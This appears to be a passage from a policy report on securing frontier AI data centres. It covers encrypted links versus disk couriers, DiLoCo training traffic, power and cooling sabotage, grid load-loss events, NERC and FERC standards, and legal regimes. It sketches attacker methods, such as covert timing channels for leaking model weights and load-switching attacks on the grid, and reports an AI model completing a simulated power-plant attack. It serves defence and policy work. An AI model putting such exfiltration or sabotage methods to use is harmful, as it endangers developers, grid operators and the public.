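Letting owners choose how to protect their links makes sense on the grid, where control centres of very different ages have to exchange data and an owner may protect a short link with locked conduit. An AI developer with the same freedom could choose a weak cipher, keep one key for years and still show an auditor a complete plan. Two new campuses built by one company don't have the grid's compatibility problem, so a regulator could reasonably set a minimum standard of encryption for them. The regulator should also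 copy the grid rule's duty to plan for outages, which the SL5 draft lacks.

### Fibre or courier

The SL5 draft treats even two encryptors as insufficient to protect a link between weight enclaves, and calls for moving large transfers on encrypted disks instead. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such a link could withstand an attack by a leading state, and ask for evidence.

The ban has little effect on a site that only runs finished models, because the developer can send one set of disks for each new version. It is a much bigger obstacle to training across sites. A 2 TB exchange takes 20 seconds over an 800 Gbit/s link. Ordinary training with 5-second batches needs 17,280 exchanges a day, while a daily courier allows one.

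Couriers carrying disks between sites take too long to deliver each exchange of gradients, however large the disks are. A courier carrying a petabyte a day moves data at an average of 93 Gbit/s, as much as a respectable network link. But each batch starts from the weights that the last exchange produced, so the sites can't save up a day's gradients and send them together.

One argument for allowing an encrypted link is that the NSA already lets agencies protect classified data, including top secret data, with two independent layers of commercial encryption. The SL5 draft's two-supplier rule comes from that programme. Disks sent by courier also depend on encryption, so trusting it there is some reason to trust it on a cable. Couriers also carry their own risks. A 90-day run with one shipment in each direction every day involves 180 shipments. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen,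 the chance of losing at least one is about 16 percent. The thief would still need the key, but would have unlimited time to look for it.

The draft also allows encrypted links between the less protected parts of the SL5 network, which hold research code and notes. Research code and notes came above the final weights in two of the three rankings in the earlier example.

A network link between sites is a risk even if nobody breaks the cipher. The encryptor on a live link is a computer that outsiders can send packets to for years, which they can't do to a disk, and the carrier intrusions show how long attackers can remain inside network equipment. The link also joins the two enclaves, so an intruder who takes over one could send commands to the other unless a filter at each end accepts only data in a fixed format.

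An intruder who is already inside could also leak data, even without a key, by making the link alternately busy and quiet while an accomplice with a tap reads the pattern as ones and zeros. A million changes a second would carry 1 Mbit/s, enough to copy the 2 TB model in 185 days without compression. Keeping the link equally full at all times closes this channel.

Opponents of links between sites are right that encryption alone isn't enough, but most of their objections concern equipment and traffic patterns, which engineers can address. A link with constant traffic, strict filters, post-quantum keys and two encryptors with no shared parts would meet many of these objections. Nobody has published a test of such a link against attackers with a state's resources. A ban is therefore defensible at SL5, but would be hard to justify at SL3 or SL4, where the expected attacker is weaker.

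### What communication-saving training changes

Some training methods need far fewer exchanges. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. In the original experiments, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. For the 2 TB model with 5-second batches, one exchange every 500 steps averages 6.4 Gbit/s.

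*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo that also lets sites train without waiting for each other. It divides the model's weights into fragments. Each site sends one fragment at a time to a central synchroniser, which combines the copies from whichever sites are ready and sends back the result. If one site drops out, the others continue. The paper reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over 2 to 5 Gbit/s connections. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training, and the resulting models averaged 64.1 and 64.4 percent respectively on benchmark tests.

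If this works for frontier models, protecting the link would become much easier. A single pair of encryptors at each end could handle 6.4 Gbit/s, an operator could realistically fill the line with dummy data, and a cut cable would no longer stop the run.

Decoupled DiLoCo sends less traffic, but that traffic is more sensitive. With ordinary gradients, a thief needs an earlier checkpoint and every later update, about 3 exabytes over 90 days. Decoupled DiLoCo sends fragments of the weights themselves, so a thief who decrypts one complete cycle of 2 TB has a working model. The synchroniser handles all the fragments, so it needs the same protection as a weight enclave. Douillard points out that the method can use existing internet connections between data centres. That would save money, but it could put the weights back on the kind of equipment that the carrier intrusions compromised.

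The synchroniser also gives attackers a way to interfere. It weights each site's contribution by the number of tokens processed, multiplied by the number of tokens per step. A compromised site that reported twice as many tokens for the same number of steps would get four times its proper weight. In a run with four equal sites, its share of the average would rise from 25 to 57 percent. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the false report would come from a site with valid keys. The synchroniser should check each report against how much work the site's hardware could have done.

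These methods don't remove the conflict with the outbound cap, because every full exchange is as large as the model. If the cap is low enough that stealing the weights would take a year, a full exchange would also take a year, unless the sites can compress their updates much more than a thief can compress the weights. The two enclaves could share a link only if the regulator treated them as one enclave with a single cap around both.

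Couriers are also still too slow for this kind of training. With one exchange a day, the copies would train for 17,280 steps between exchanges, about 35 times as many as in the original DiLoCo result, and might drift too far apart to combine well. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily exchanges by disk could work for reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which separate sites can make independently.

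Suppose a second enclave produces 10 million tokens of attempts a second. At 4 bytes each, that is about 3.5 TB a day, which fits on a few disks. The courier takes the disks to the main enclave and returns with 2 TB of updated weights, so the second enclave always works with a model that is a day or two old. Before building the second site, a developer could measure how much this delay slows learning by training in one building and delaying each exchange by a day.

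## Buildings, power, cooling and the connection to the grid

An attacker who can't break the encryption on a link between two sites may still be able to shut down both sites by attacking their power and cooling equipment. A large campus draws as much electricity as a city, so an intruder who controls its power systems could also disturb the local grid.

### Stopping a site through its power or cooling

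Transformers lower the voltage of the electricity arriving from the grid, and switchgear divides it among the halls. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with fast electronics, takes over if the grid voltage moves outside set limits. The batteries last for minutes, long enough for backup generators to start. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns that attackers could compromise the software that runs the UPS, generators, cooling and building, or the remote access that vendors use to maintain them (IFP, 2026).

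A cooling failure leaves the least time to react. If the pumps stop in a rack that draws 130 kilowatts and holds 100 litres of water, the water warms by 30°C in about a minute and a half. Accelerators slow down and then switch off to prevent heat damage, so the usual result is lost computing time.

Each stoppage delays a training run by the length of the stoppage plus the time needed to redo the work done since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every four hours, that work averages two hours, so one six-hour stoppage delays the run by about eight hours, while six one-hour stoppages delay it by about 18. A saboteur could therefore do more damage with short, irregular faults than with one long outage, and the faults might look like poor maintenance.

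In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. Many data centres rely on similar generators for backup power. Destroyed equipment can take a long time to replace, and a large transformer can take two years or more.

AI models are making such attacks easier. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, in which the attacker must take over an operator's screen, decode an unfamiliar control protocol and disrupt a power plant's pumps and valves. According to IFP, the best model in March 2026 completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps. In May, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven in 3 of 10 attempts. IFP acknowledges that this doesn't prove the model could break into a well-secured plant. But according to a CISA advisory mentioned in Texas RE's *Main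 Articles* (2026), attackers are already exploiting programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, across several kinds of infrastructure.

The basic defence is to keep OT on its own network. This is harder at an AI site because the software that schedules jobs needs data on available power and cooling. A data diode can solve part of the problem by carrying temperature and power readings to the cluster without letting an intruder there send commands to the pumps.

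### Three faults in Virginia

The clearest evidence of how data centres can affect the grid comes from accidents. Data centres in northern Virginia took demand off the grid after a lightning fault on 10 July 2024. They did so again on 17 February 2025, removing about 1,500 MW, according to PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states. On 22 July 2026 they removed about 3,800 MW, the largest such event PJM has had. All three events were responses to grid faults, not attacks.

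*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes the 2026 event almost second by second, with preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. At 07:56 a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because the bolts were badly tightened and the joint overheated. Breakers cut off the fault within a twentieth of a second, as designed. Automatic equipment then tried several times to reconnect the line, and during these attempts data centres with 2,970 MW of demand switched to backup power. The loss of demand raised the voltage, and 67 seconds later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. One data centre also fed current back into the broken line three times.

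Supply now exceeded demand, so the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092. Neighbouring grids absorbed much of the surplus at first, and flows out of PJM rose by about 3,200 MW in half a minute. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. The customers reconnected within half an hour. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that sensors detected voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

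PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" for a fault that breakers had cleared normally. However, an engineer who designs electrical systems for data centres, writing in POWER (2026), calls each transfer to battery power a clean success because the computers keep running. The grid had trouble because thousands of these transfers happened at once.

PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, so a grid serving 100,000 MW of demand can absorb losing nearly 4 percent of that demand in a single morning. A larger loss is possible. Northern Virginia's two main clusters of data centres have peak demands of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, though the peaks may not coincide, and IFP reports that Dominion had requests to connect another 70,000 MW.

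### Switching the load on purpose

An attacker could cause such a loss deliberately and choose the worst moment. IFP describes a scenario, which NERC's experts call "Flash Load", in which an intruder takes over a site's load-management software and repeatedly starts and stops very large jobs. Tens of thousands of accelerators can drop or resume a gigawatt of demand in a fraction of a second, whereas an aluminium smelter's equipment takes seconds or minutes to change its power draw.

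Smaller swings in power use already happen by accident. When all the accelerators in a training run wait for a checkpoint, their power use falls at the same time, by tens of megawatts even in an early, fairly small cluster. Some operators run dummy calculations to keep power use steady, which at gigawatt scale wastes tens of millions of dollars of electricity a year.

Repeated swings could be harder for a grid to handle than one large loss, because each new swing can undo the operators' last correction. How much harm they would do is uncertain, because the events in Virginia were single losses that the customers soon reversed, and the outcome of an attack would depend on how many large sites the intruder controlled. The attacker wouldn't need the model weights, and access to the job scheduler might be enough. A customer who rents a large share of a cloud campus could start and stop its own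 jobs without breaking in.

The site can use a battery to physically limit swings in its demand on the grid. If all the accelerators on the 600 MW campus stopped at once and its grid demand had to fall steadily to zero over ten minutes, the battery would have to absorb 600 MW at first and 50 megawatt-hours in total. This would work against an intruder only if the battery's controls were not connected to any network. The battery would also have to be on the grid side of the UPS, because a UPS that switches to backup power takes the building behind it off the grid.

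### The first reliability standards for computing sites

NERC's reliability standards have not applied to data centres, which the grid has treated as ordinary customers. NERC began to change this in 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | NERC proposes registering computing sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts or more |
| 4 May | NERC issues a Level 3 alert and a voluntary guideline |
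| 16 July | FERC orders NERC to file standards by 31 December and a work plan for further ones by 1 March 2027 |
| 19 August to 18 September | NERC takes comments on its draft standards and on a new threshold of 50 MW at 100 kilovolts |
| By 15 October | The standards pass the industry's final ballot |
| November | NERC files its proposal with FERC |

NERC has issued an alert about large computing loads at Level 3, its highest level. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the alert isn't a standard but does require registered organisations to assess and report on how they model, study and protect against these loads. NERC sent it to grid planners and operators, not to data centres. A separate voluntary guideline covers security, and recommends separating networks, encrypting communications, controlling remote access,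 checking suppliers and testing defences.

FERC turned NERC's plan into a legal deadline. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) said the problem needed more certainty than voluntary timelines could give. The Virginia event happened six days later.

NERC (2026) put out for comment three new draft standards and draft changes to two existing ones. CLO-001 covers how a site connects and what data it gives engineers for their simulations. CLO-002 covers the data and communications that grid operators need from day to day. CLO-003 covers recording disturbances and coordinating the site's protective equipment with the grid's. Engineers could use the simulation data and recordings to predict an event like the one in July and to work out afterwards what happened.

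The first set doesn't cover ride-through, meaning the voltage changes a site must tolerate before it disconnects. PJM expects NERC to add this in 2027. Texas regulators approved a ride-through rule for large computing loads on 9 July, to take effect on 1 August, according to the *PUCT Report* (2026) from ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. A NERC working group has suggested using the Texas rule as a baseline for the whole continent, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. PJM filed its own ride-through rules on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Ride-through rules should reduce accidental disconnections, but an intruder who can change a UPS's settings could still make a site disconnect.

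The higher threshold leaves out some sites that this kind of attacker might use. The hypothetical 40 MW serving site would have met the April size threshold but falls below the new one. A hundred such sites would draw 4,000 MW, more than Virginia lost in July, and an attacker might reach many of them through one equipment vendor. NERC's definition also covers only sites that draw power through equipment connected to the bulk grid. A campus that generated all its own electricity would be exempt, even if it held the most dangerous model in the country. This is reasonable for a rule about the grid, but a regulator couldn't use NERC's register as a complete list of frontier sites.

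### Security is missing from the first standards

Everything published about the new standards' scope suggests that they impose no cyber security duty. None of the three titles mentions security. The drafts borrow wording from existing standards on operating data, communications, protection and disturbance records, according to Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas. IFP reviewed the drafting team's answers to comments in May and found neither cyber nor physical security among the team's priorities. Only ERCOT had directly raised critical infrastructure protection, and it suggested leaving the subject to a second phase. The team did not move security into the first phase or promise a date for it.

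FERC's July order doesn't mention cyber security either. FERC could have included it, since reliability standards can legally cover cyber security, according to Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). The standards filed in November won't be binding until FERC approves them, and IFP expected no enforceable duties before 2028.

NERC's next opportunity to include security is in the work plan due on 1 March 2027. FERC asked for the plan to set out the next steps towards further standards, but said it didn't expect a complete forecast. Ride-through is the only item the plan is already expected to cover. If the plan omits security, large sites will have to send grid operators more data without any duty to protect the systems that produce it. CIP-012 wouldn't fill this gap, because it covers only links between control centres.

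### Faster connection in return for security

In the spring of 2026, IFP proposed a quicker route called "speed for security". Developers often wait years for a grid connection, so the government could offer a shorter wait to those that accept security controls. At the assumed cost of $600,000 an hour for idle accelerators, each month's delay costs the 600 MW campus about $430 million. A developer could spend tens of millions of dollars on security and still gain from connecting a month earlier.

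The proposal builds on a faster route to grid connection that the Department of Energy had asked FERC to consider for sites that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. Sites using this route would have to meet nine conditions, while the rest would wait for NERC's standards. The conditions cover only systems that can affect the grid, so most would do little to protect an AI model.

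| Condition for the fast lane | Would it also help protect model weights? |
|---|---|
| List the OT and communication routes that face the grid | A little, by revealing forgotten routes into the site |
| Separate office, AI and OT networks | Yes |
| Authenticate and encrypt operating commands where feasible | Little |
| Use multi-factor authentication, logging and strict limits on vendors' access | Partly, if vendors could otherwise reach the cluster |
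| Find and patch flaws in operating systems for power and cooling | Indirectly |
| Control changes to protection settings, load management, backup generation and the use of the computers | Partly, because load-management software may reach the cluster |
| Tell the grid operator promptly about cyber incidents that could affect demand | No |
| Guard the site's substations, relay panels, telecoms and backup power | Little, because these are usually outside the data halls |
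| Pass an outside assessment before connecting and at intervals afterwards | Only for the systems it covers |

IFP also wanted FERC to order NERC to write CIP standards for computing sites by the end of 2026. FERC has adopted neither idea. In June it told six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) lists five subjects in those orders, from study procedures to flexible service, none of which is security.

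The industry's most likely objection is delay. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, opposed PJM's plan to study new power plants and data centres together because the plan might complicate and slow connections. The group was not discussing security controls, but the same complaint would apply to an assessment that a site had to pass before it could switch on. A shortage of qualified assessors could delay connections even in the fast lane.

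Companies could also object that existing CIP standards make new ones redundant. IFP answers that most of the grid's own OT is now outside the stricter tiers of those standards, as NERC's review found. It might be harder to answer the legal objection that states regulate retail electricity service and that passwords inside a private building are outside FERC's authority. IFP relies on the Federal Power Act, which gives NERC authority over users of the bulk grid as well as its owners and operators.

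Under the proposal, a careless company could avoid the controls by waiting in the ordinary queue, a weakness that industry has less reason to raise. But the proposal does aim the controls at the sites that need them most. A site that cuts its demand on request needs a channel through which a person or program can order the cut, and an attacker who wanted to switch the load would target that channel first.

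### Building to secure-facility rules

The United States has long had rules for buildings that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Under Intelligence Community Directive 705, the walls, floor and ceiling of a secure room must form one continuous perimeter with alarms and controlled entrances. Any duct or similar opening larger than 96 square inches, about 25 cm square, needs bars or an equivalent barrier. People must leave their phones outside, and an official has to accredit the room before anyone uses it.

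The rules also cover construction, because builders working for a spy service could compromise an otherwise secure building. In the 1980s the United States found that Soviet workers had hidden listening devices in the concrete of its new embassy in Moscow. It eventually removed the top floors and rebuilt them with its own vetted workers. A developer faces the same risk on a campus where thousands of contractors are working to a tight schedule. It can limit this risk by buying materials at random from ordinary stock, watching the work on the most sensitive halls and inspecting walls before workers close them.

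A regulator could base much of an SL5 building code on these rules, but would have to adapt them. They were written mainly for offices and small computer rooms, while a hall of liquid-cooled racks needs large pipes, heavy power cables and bundles of fibre running through its walls. Accreditation also needs a government sponsor, which a private developer with no classified contract doesn't have.

### Shielding against emitted signals

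Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals as its currents change, and a nearby receiver can sometimes reconstruct the data. The US government calls this problem, and its protections against it, TEMPEST. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that someone outside a building could use a modified television set to reproduce the picture on a computer screen inside.

A common US specification for shielded rooms requires them to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of the power. Because a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, a receiver that could just detect a signal 100 m from an unshielded hall would have to be within about a millimetre of the source to detect it through the shield. Every door needs a conductive seal, and every cable entering the hall needs a filter, since a wire can carry signals out past the shield.

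There is little evidence that a distant spy could steal a frontier model in this way. Researchers have recovered the weights of small neural networks from Nvidia chips made for small devices, but they held a probe close to the chip. In a hall with thousands of accelerators, the signals overlap. Shielding is easier to justify for encryption keys, which are only a few hundred bits long, and for any cable that carries unencrypted weights.

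The utility measures how much electricity the site uses, and someone watching the meter could see when a training run starts and when it fails. An intruder inside the site could also signal to them by raising and lowering the load. At one bit a second, sending a 256-bit key would take about four minutes, but sending a 2 TB model would take about 500,000 years. A battery that smooths the site's demand for the grid's benefit would also blur this signal.

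### Drones, gunfire and fire

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near an Amazon site in Bahrain damaged that site too. Amazon reported structural damage, power outages, and water damage from firefighting. The company spreads each of its cloud regions over several separate sites so that customers can survive the loss of one, but the strikes disrupted two of the three sites in its Emirates region.

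These sites ran ordinary cloud services, but frontier sites may face the same danger. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Even RAND's SL5 doesn't cover missiles. A private company can't run its own air defence, and US law prevents most companies even from jamming or shooting down a drone over their own property. Governments can provide air defence and decide which models companies may keep within range of an enemy.

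In the United States, a more likely weapon is a rifle, which was used in the attack on the Moore County substations. NERC's physical security standard, CIP-014, applies to the owners of transmission equipment, so it may not cover a substation that belongs to the data centre. Walls that block the line of sight, transformers placed well apart and a spare unit kept elsewhere would all reduce downtime. If the 600 MW campus had three transformers and could run on any two, an attacker would have to destroy two to reduce its output. A site with only one transformer could be offline for months or years if that transformer were destroyed.

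A developer can make physical attacks less damaging by spreading its computers over several sites, without storing its weights at every site. It can keep one encrypted copy of the weights in a distant vault and build spare computing capacity that holds no weights until it is needed.

A fire or an explosion can also become a security breach. Firefighters have to enter at once, without escorts or background checks, and contractors may work for weeks in the damaged building among disks that still hold checkpoints. Weights on disk survive a power failure, unlike those in an accelerator's memory, which disappear soon afterwards. The operator should therefore encrypt every disk and keep the keys in devices that erase them if someone forces the devices open. It should keep a second set of keys at another site so that it can still recover the model.

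## Making the requirements binding and checking them

Most of the controls described so far are optional for a private AI developer. A government can make a control compulsory by passing a law, by writing it into supply contracts, or by withholding something the developer needs, such as an export licence or a grid connection, until the developer complies. Lawsuits and insurance can also push a company to adopt a control that no law requires. Several governments have begun to use these methods, but no public rule yet combines a detailed minimum standard for frontier AI sites with outside inspection.

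### The legal position in December 2026

| Example | Legal status | Demand on security | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft on AI data centres | Voluntary; comments closed on 25 September | None; it offers advice | Everyone, unless a contract adopts it |
| Section 1513 of the US defence policy act for 2026 | Law since December 2025, but binds contractors only once the Defense Department changes its procurement rules | Controls in proportion to the risk of theft or tampering | Developers without a defence contract |
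| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a security policy and follow it | Developers below its size thresholds |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | "Adequate" protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | Models that nobody offers in the EU |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Applies through national laws, which many countries passed late | Risk management and fast incident reports | Companies' in-house data centres |
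| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Introduced in November 2025; most duties need further regulations | Risk management and fast incident reports | In-house sites below 10 MW |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments, signed in September 2026 | Outside auditors by 31 December | Companies that haven't signed |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and alteration, but the law sets no minimum standard for that protection. A developer must report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a spy service could copy a model without triggering a report. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than half a percent of the extra $233 million that the developer in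 the earlier example should spend for society's sake.

The EU AI Act has larger penalties, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers the most capable general-purpose models and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to more specific measures, such as keeping a register of every device that holds weights, encrypting stored weights and arranging outside security reviews. Each signatory chooses which attackers to defend against and must include non-state hackers and insiders, but the code doesn't name states. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that its protection is adequate. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own American offices, which may be its most dangerous.

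NIS2, the EU's general cyber security directive, covers companies that sell data centre services. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident. The directive's preamble excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes, so a developer could avoid this category by building its own campus. The UK bill covers in-house data centres of 10 MW or more, as well as those of 1 MW or more that serve customers. The hypothetical 40 MW serving site would qualify either way. Neither the directive nor the bill has a special rule for model weights.

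In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the nearest deadlines. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for deciding what they should check. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline would not be breaking the law.

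The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector under CISA, with federal baselines for cyber and physical security. Designating a sector doesn't by itself impose security duties on companies, so the baselines would matter more than the designation.

### Contracts, licences and lawsuits

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is the closest thing to a federal security law for AI models. It directs the Defense Department to write a framework covering insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft, and then to require contractors to follow it. The strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. The requirements will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so they could cover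 a cloud company as well as the developer.

The section defines the protected technology as AI that the department acquires, together with its weights, code, training data and methods. A newer model that the developer keeps for its own research seems to fall outside that definition, even on the same campus. The government's existing approval scheme for cloud services has a similar gap. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that a developer can sell a model to agencies through an approved cloud without applying the full set of controls to the systems where it builds its models.

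Congress set no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) notes that the department only had to send Congress an update by 16 June 2026. The law firm compares the task with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's scheme for checking contractors' security. CMMC began with the defence act for 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. If the AI rules took as long, they would bind contractors in late 2031.

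Export licences can work faster because the government can refuse a shipment of chips. The US Commerce Department has a programme that pre-approves foreign data centres to receive advanced chips, and applicants have to describe their physical and network security. This gives Washington influence over a campus in the Gulf but not over one in Texas, which needs no export licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to put stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill. Other federal powers depend on a foreign connection. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists reviews of foreign investment, which let officials impose conditions on who owns a site, and a Justice Department data security programme that limits foreign access to Americans' sensitive data. A domestic developer with American investors could comply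 with all of these and still protect its model weights badly.

Faster grid connections would be a strong incentive for domestic sites to meet security requirements, but FERC has not adopted the proposal to offer them in return.

Lawsuits could give a voluntary standard legal weight after a breach. In a negligence case, a US court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that plaintiffs, auditors and regulators may judge "reasonable" security by a voluntary NIST profile. But a fraud victim would have to prove that the criminal used the developer's stolen model, which is nearly impossible when the harm is diffuse.

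Insurers can demand controls before they sell a policy. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel an Illinois company's cyber policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. Insurance is least useful against state-backed attackers, whom operators of frontier sites fear most, because insurers have little reason to demand defences against attacks they won't pay for. Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude, from 2023, state-backed attacks severe enough to impair a country's ability to function.

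### The missing full standard

Any of these routes would work better with an agreed standard to cite. The White House's AI Action Plan called for one in July 2025, and NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) became responsible for the work. Guo and Tomlinson describe the framework for the whole data centre as "an ongoing effort", and their draft covers only the computing environment.

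NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced a July workshop to hear what government, industry and researchers want from the standards. According to the agenda (NIST, 2026), Tomlinson presented CAISI's "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" in the same session as talks on RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 overlay. Another member of the SL5 group presented AI705, which adapts the secure-room rules of Intelligence Community Directive 705 to AI data centres. CAISI could base much of a full standard on this work.

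The finished standard would still be voluntary for private companies until a contract or law cited it. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, says this may happen. It also notes that NIST's draft treats security on shared sites as a joint responsibility but emphasizes the operator's duties more than those of customers or model owners. If a contract copied that emphasis, a cloud company could be held responsible for model weights that its customer handles carelessly.

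### What older security regimes did well and badly

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied eight US schemes that impose security rules on outside organisations, covering chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, cloud services for government, and two kinds of defence contractor. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security between January and March 2025, though few of them worked at an AI company at the time. The study can show where schemes failed to get companies to comply, but not which scheme protects best, because too little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations became.

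Mitch and colleagues conclude that a working scheme needs four elements: a leading body with enough authority and staff, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it.

Security requirements are hard to enforce without enough staff. The US health privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but the number of federal investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023. At one point there were 60, or one for more than 16,000 organisations. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, fell so far behind with applications that some agencies used unapproved services. An AI regulator would have an easier task, because perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models.

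These cases show most clearly that self-assessment needs outside checks. HIPAA relied mainly on self-assessment in its early years, and when officials began auditing a sample of organisations, they found many without basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors assess their own compliance. Audits in 2019 found that some did not use multi-factor authentication or handle software flaws adequately, and the department now requires outside assessments for many contracts.

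Nuclear power has the strongest enforcement, because a plant can't operate without a licence that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can suspend or revoke. The NRC also requires plants to report security problems and sends inspectors to plants where problems recur. Across the schemes, regulators used punishment sparingly and usually gave organisations time to correct their faults. Under HIPAA, public embarrassment adds pressure, because the government lists large breaches on a website known as the "wall of shame".

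For AI, Mitch and colleagues outline three schemes and one purely voluntary arrangement. They expect a law with a government regulator to bring the most security and the heaviest burden. Procurement rules would apply only to companies that want to sell to the federal government. An industry body that certified its own members would create the weakest incentives of the three, because companies could choose not to join.

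The proposed law would sort developers by training computation. Those above 10^26 operations would have to defend against states and undergo government penetration tests, those between 10^23 and 10^26 would have yearly audits, and the rest would certify themselves. These thresholds are already dated. The hypothetical 600 MW campus would pass 10^23 operations in under six minutes, and OpenAI used about three times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020. The middle tier would therefore include many harmless models, and the top tier wouldn't separate a dangerous model from an ordinary large one.

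The proposed penalties are more convincing. A critical failure would cost at least $10 million plus, for example, $5 million a day until the company fixed it, capped at a share of revenue such as 2 percent. Such a fine would take about 45 days to exceed the $233 million that the developer in the earlier example saves by underspending. The regulator could also halt training, which would be a larger penalty because idle accelerators would cost the 600 MW campus about $14 million a day at the rate assumed earlier.

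### The chemical programme that lapsed

Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006 because terrorists could steal dangerous chemicals or release them near homes. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site, according to figures that Mitch and colleagues cite from CISA, which ran the programme.

A facility had to report to the government if it held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed chemicals. Officials then assessed how attractive the site was to attackers and how much harm an attack could do. They released most sites from further duties and put each of the others in one of four risk tiers. A tiered site had to meet 18 standards, such as deterring theft, controlling entry and securing its computers, but it could choose its own methods. It wrote a security plan, and inspectors visited before officials approved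 the plan.

AI sites could go through the same two steps. A site's size would determine who must register, and independent tests of its models would determine the tier.

The programme's weakness was that its authority would expire unless Congress kept extending it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the authority lapsed. CISA could no longer inspect sites, enforce their security plans or screen their workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. Auditors had also reported in 2020 that the government had not updated the programme's cyber security guidance for more than ten years.

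The government's rules for its own data centres lapsed in the same way on 30 September 2026, and the law behind them expired a day later. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* (2026) reports that, of the 21 agencies with data centres, none had fully met every rule by August and only four had fully met the one on information and physical security. An expiry date can force lawmakers to reconsider an outdated rule, but it can also lead companies to delay expensive building work in the hope that the rule will lapse. A security law for AI sites could set a review date for its technical requirements but make the regulator's authority permanent.

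### What 21 experts recommended

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) drew on interviews and written input from 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security. It made four recommendations for Western governments, with matching steps for the United States.

The first is a security standard for AI data centres that starts with current best practice and rises in phases to protection against attacks by leading states. Governments could then cite the standard in purchases and export licences, and companies could use it to show investors and insurers how secure they are. NIST has begun this work.

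IAPS also wants public money for defences that the market neglects, especially against signal leaks from AI chips, tampering in the supply chain and theft of weights. It suggests two new programme managers at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It recommends mapping Chinese-made components and moving their production, which the Commerce Department could support with import rules and conditions on export licences.

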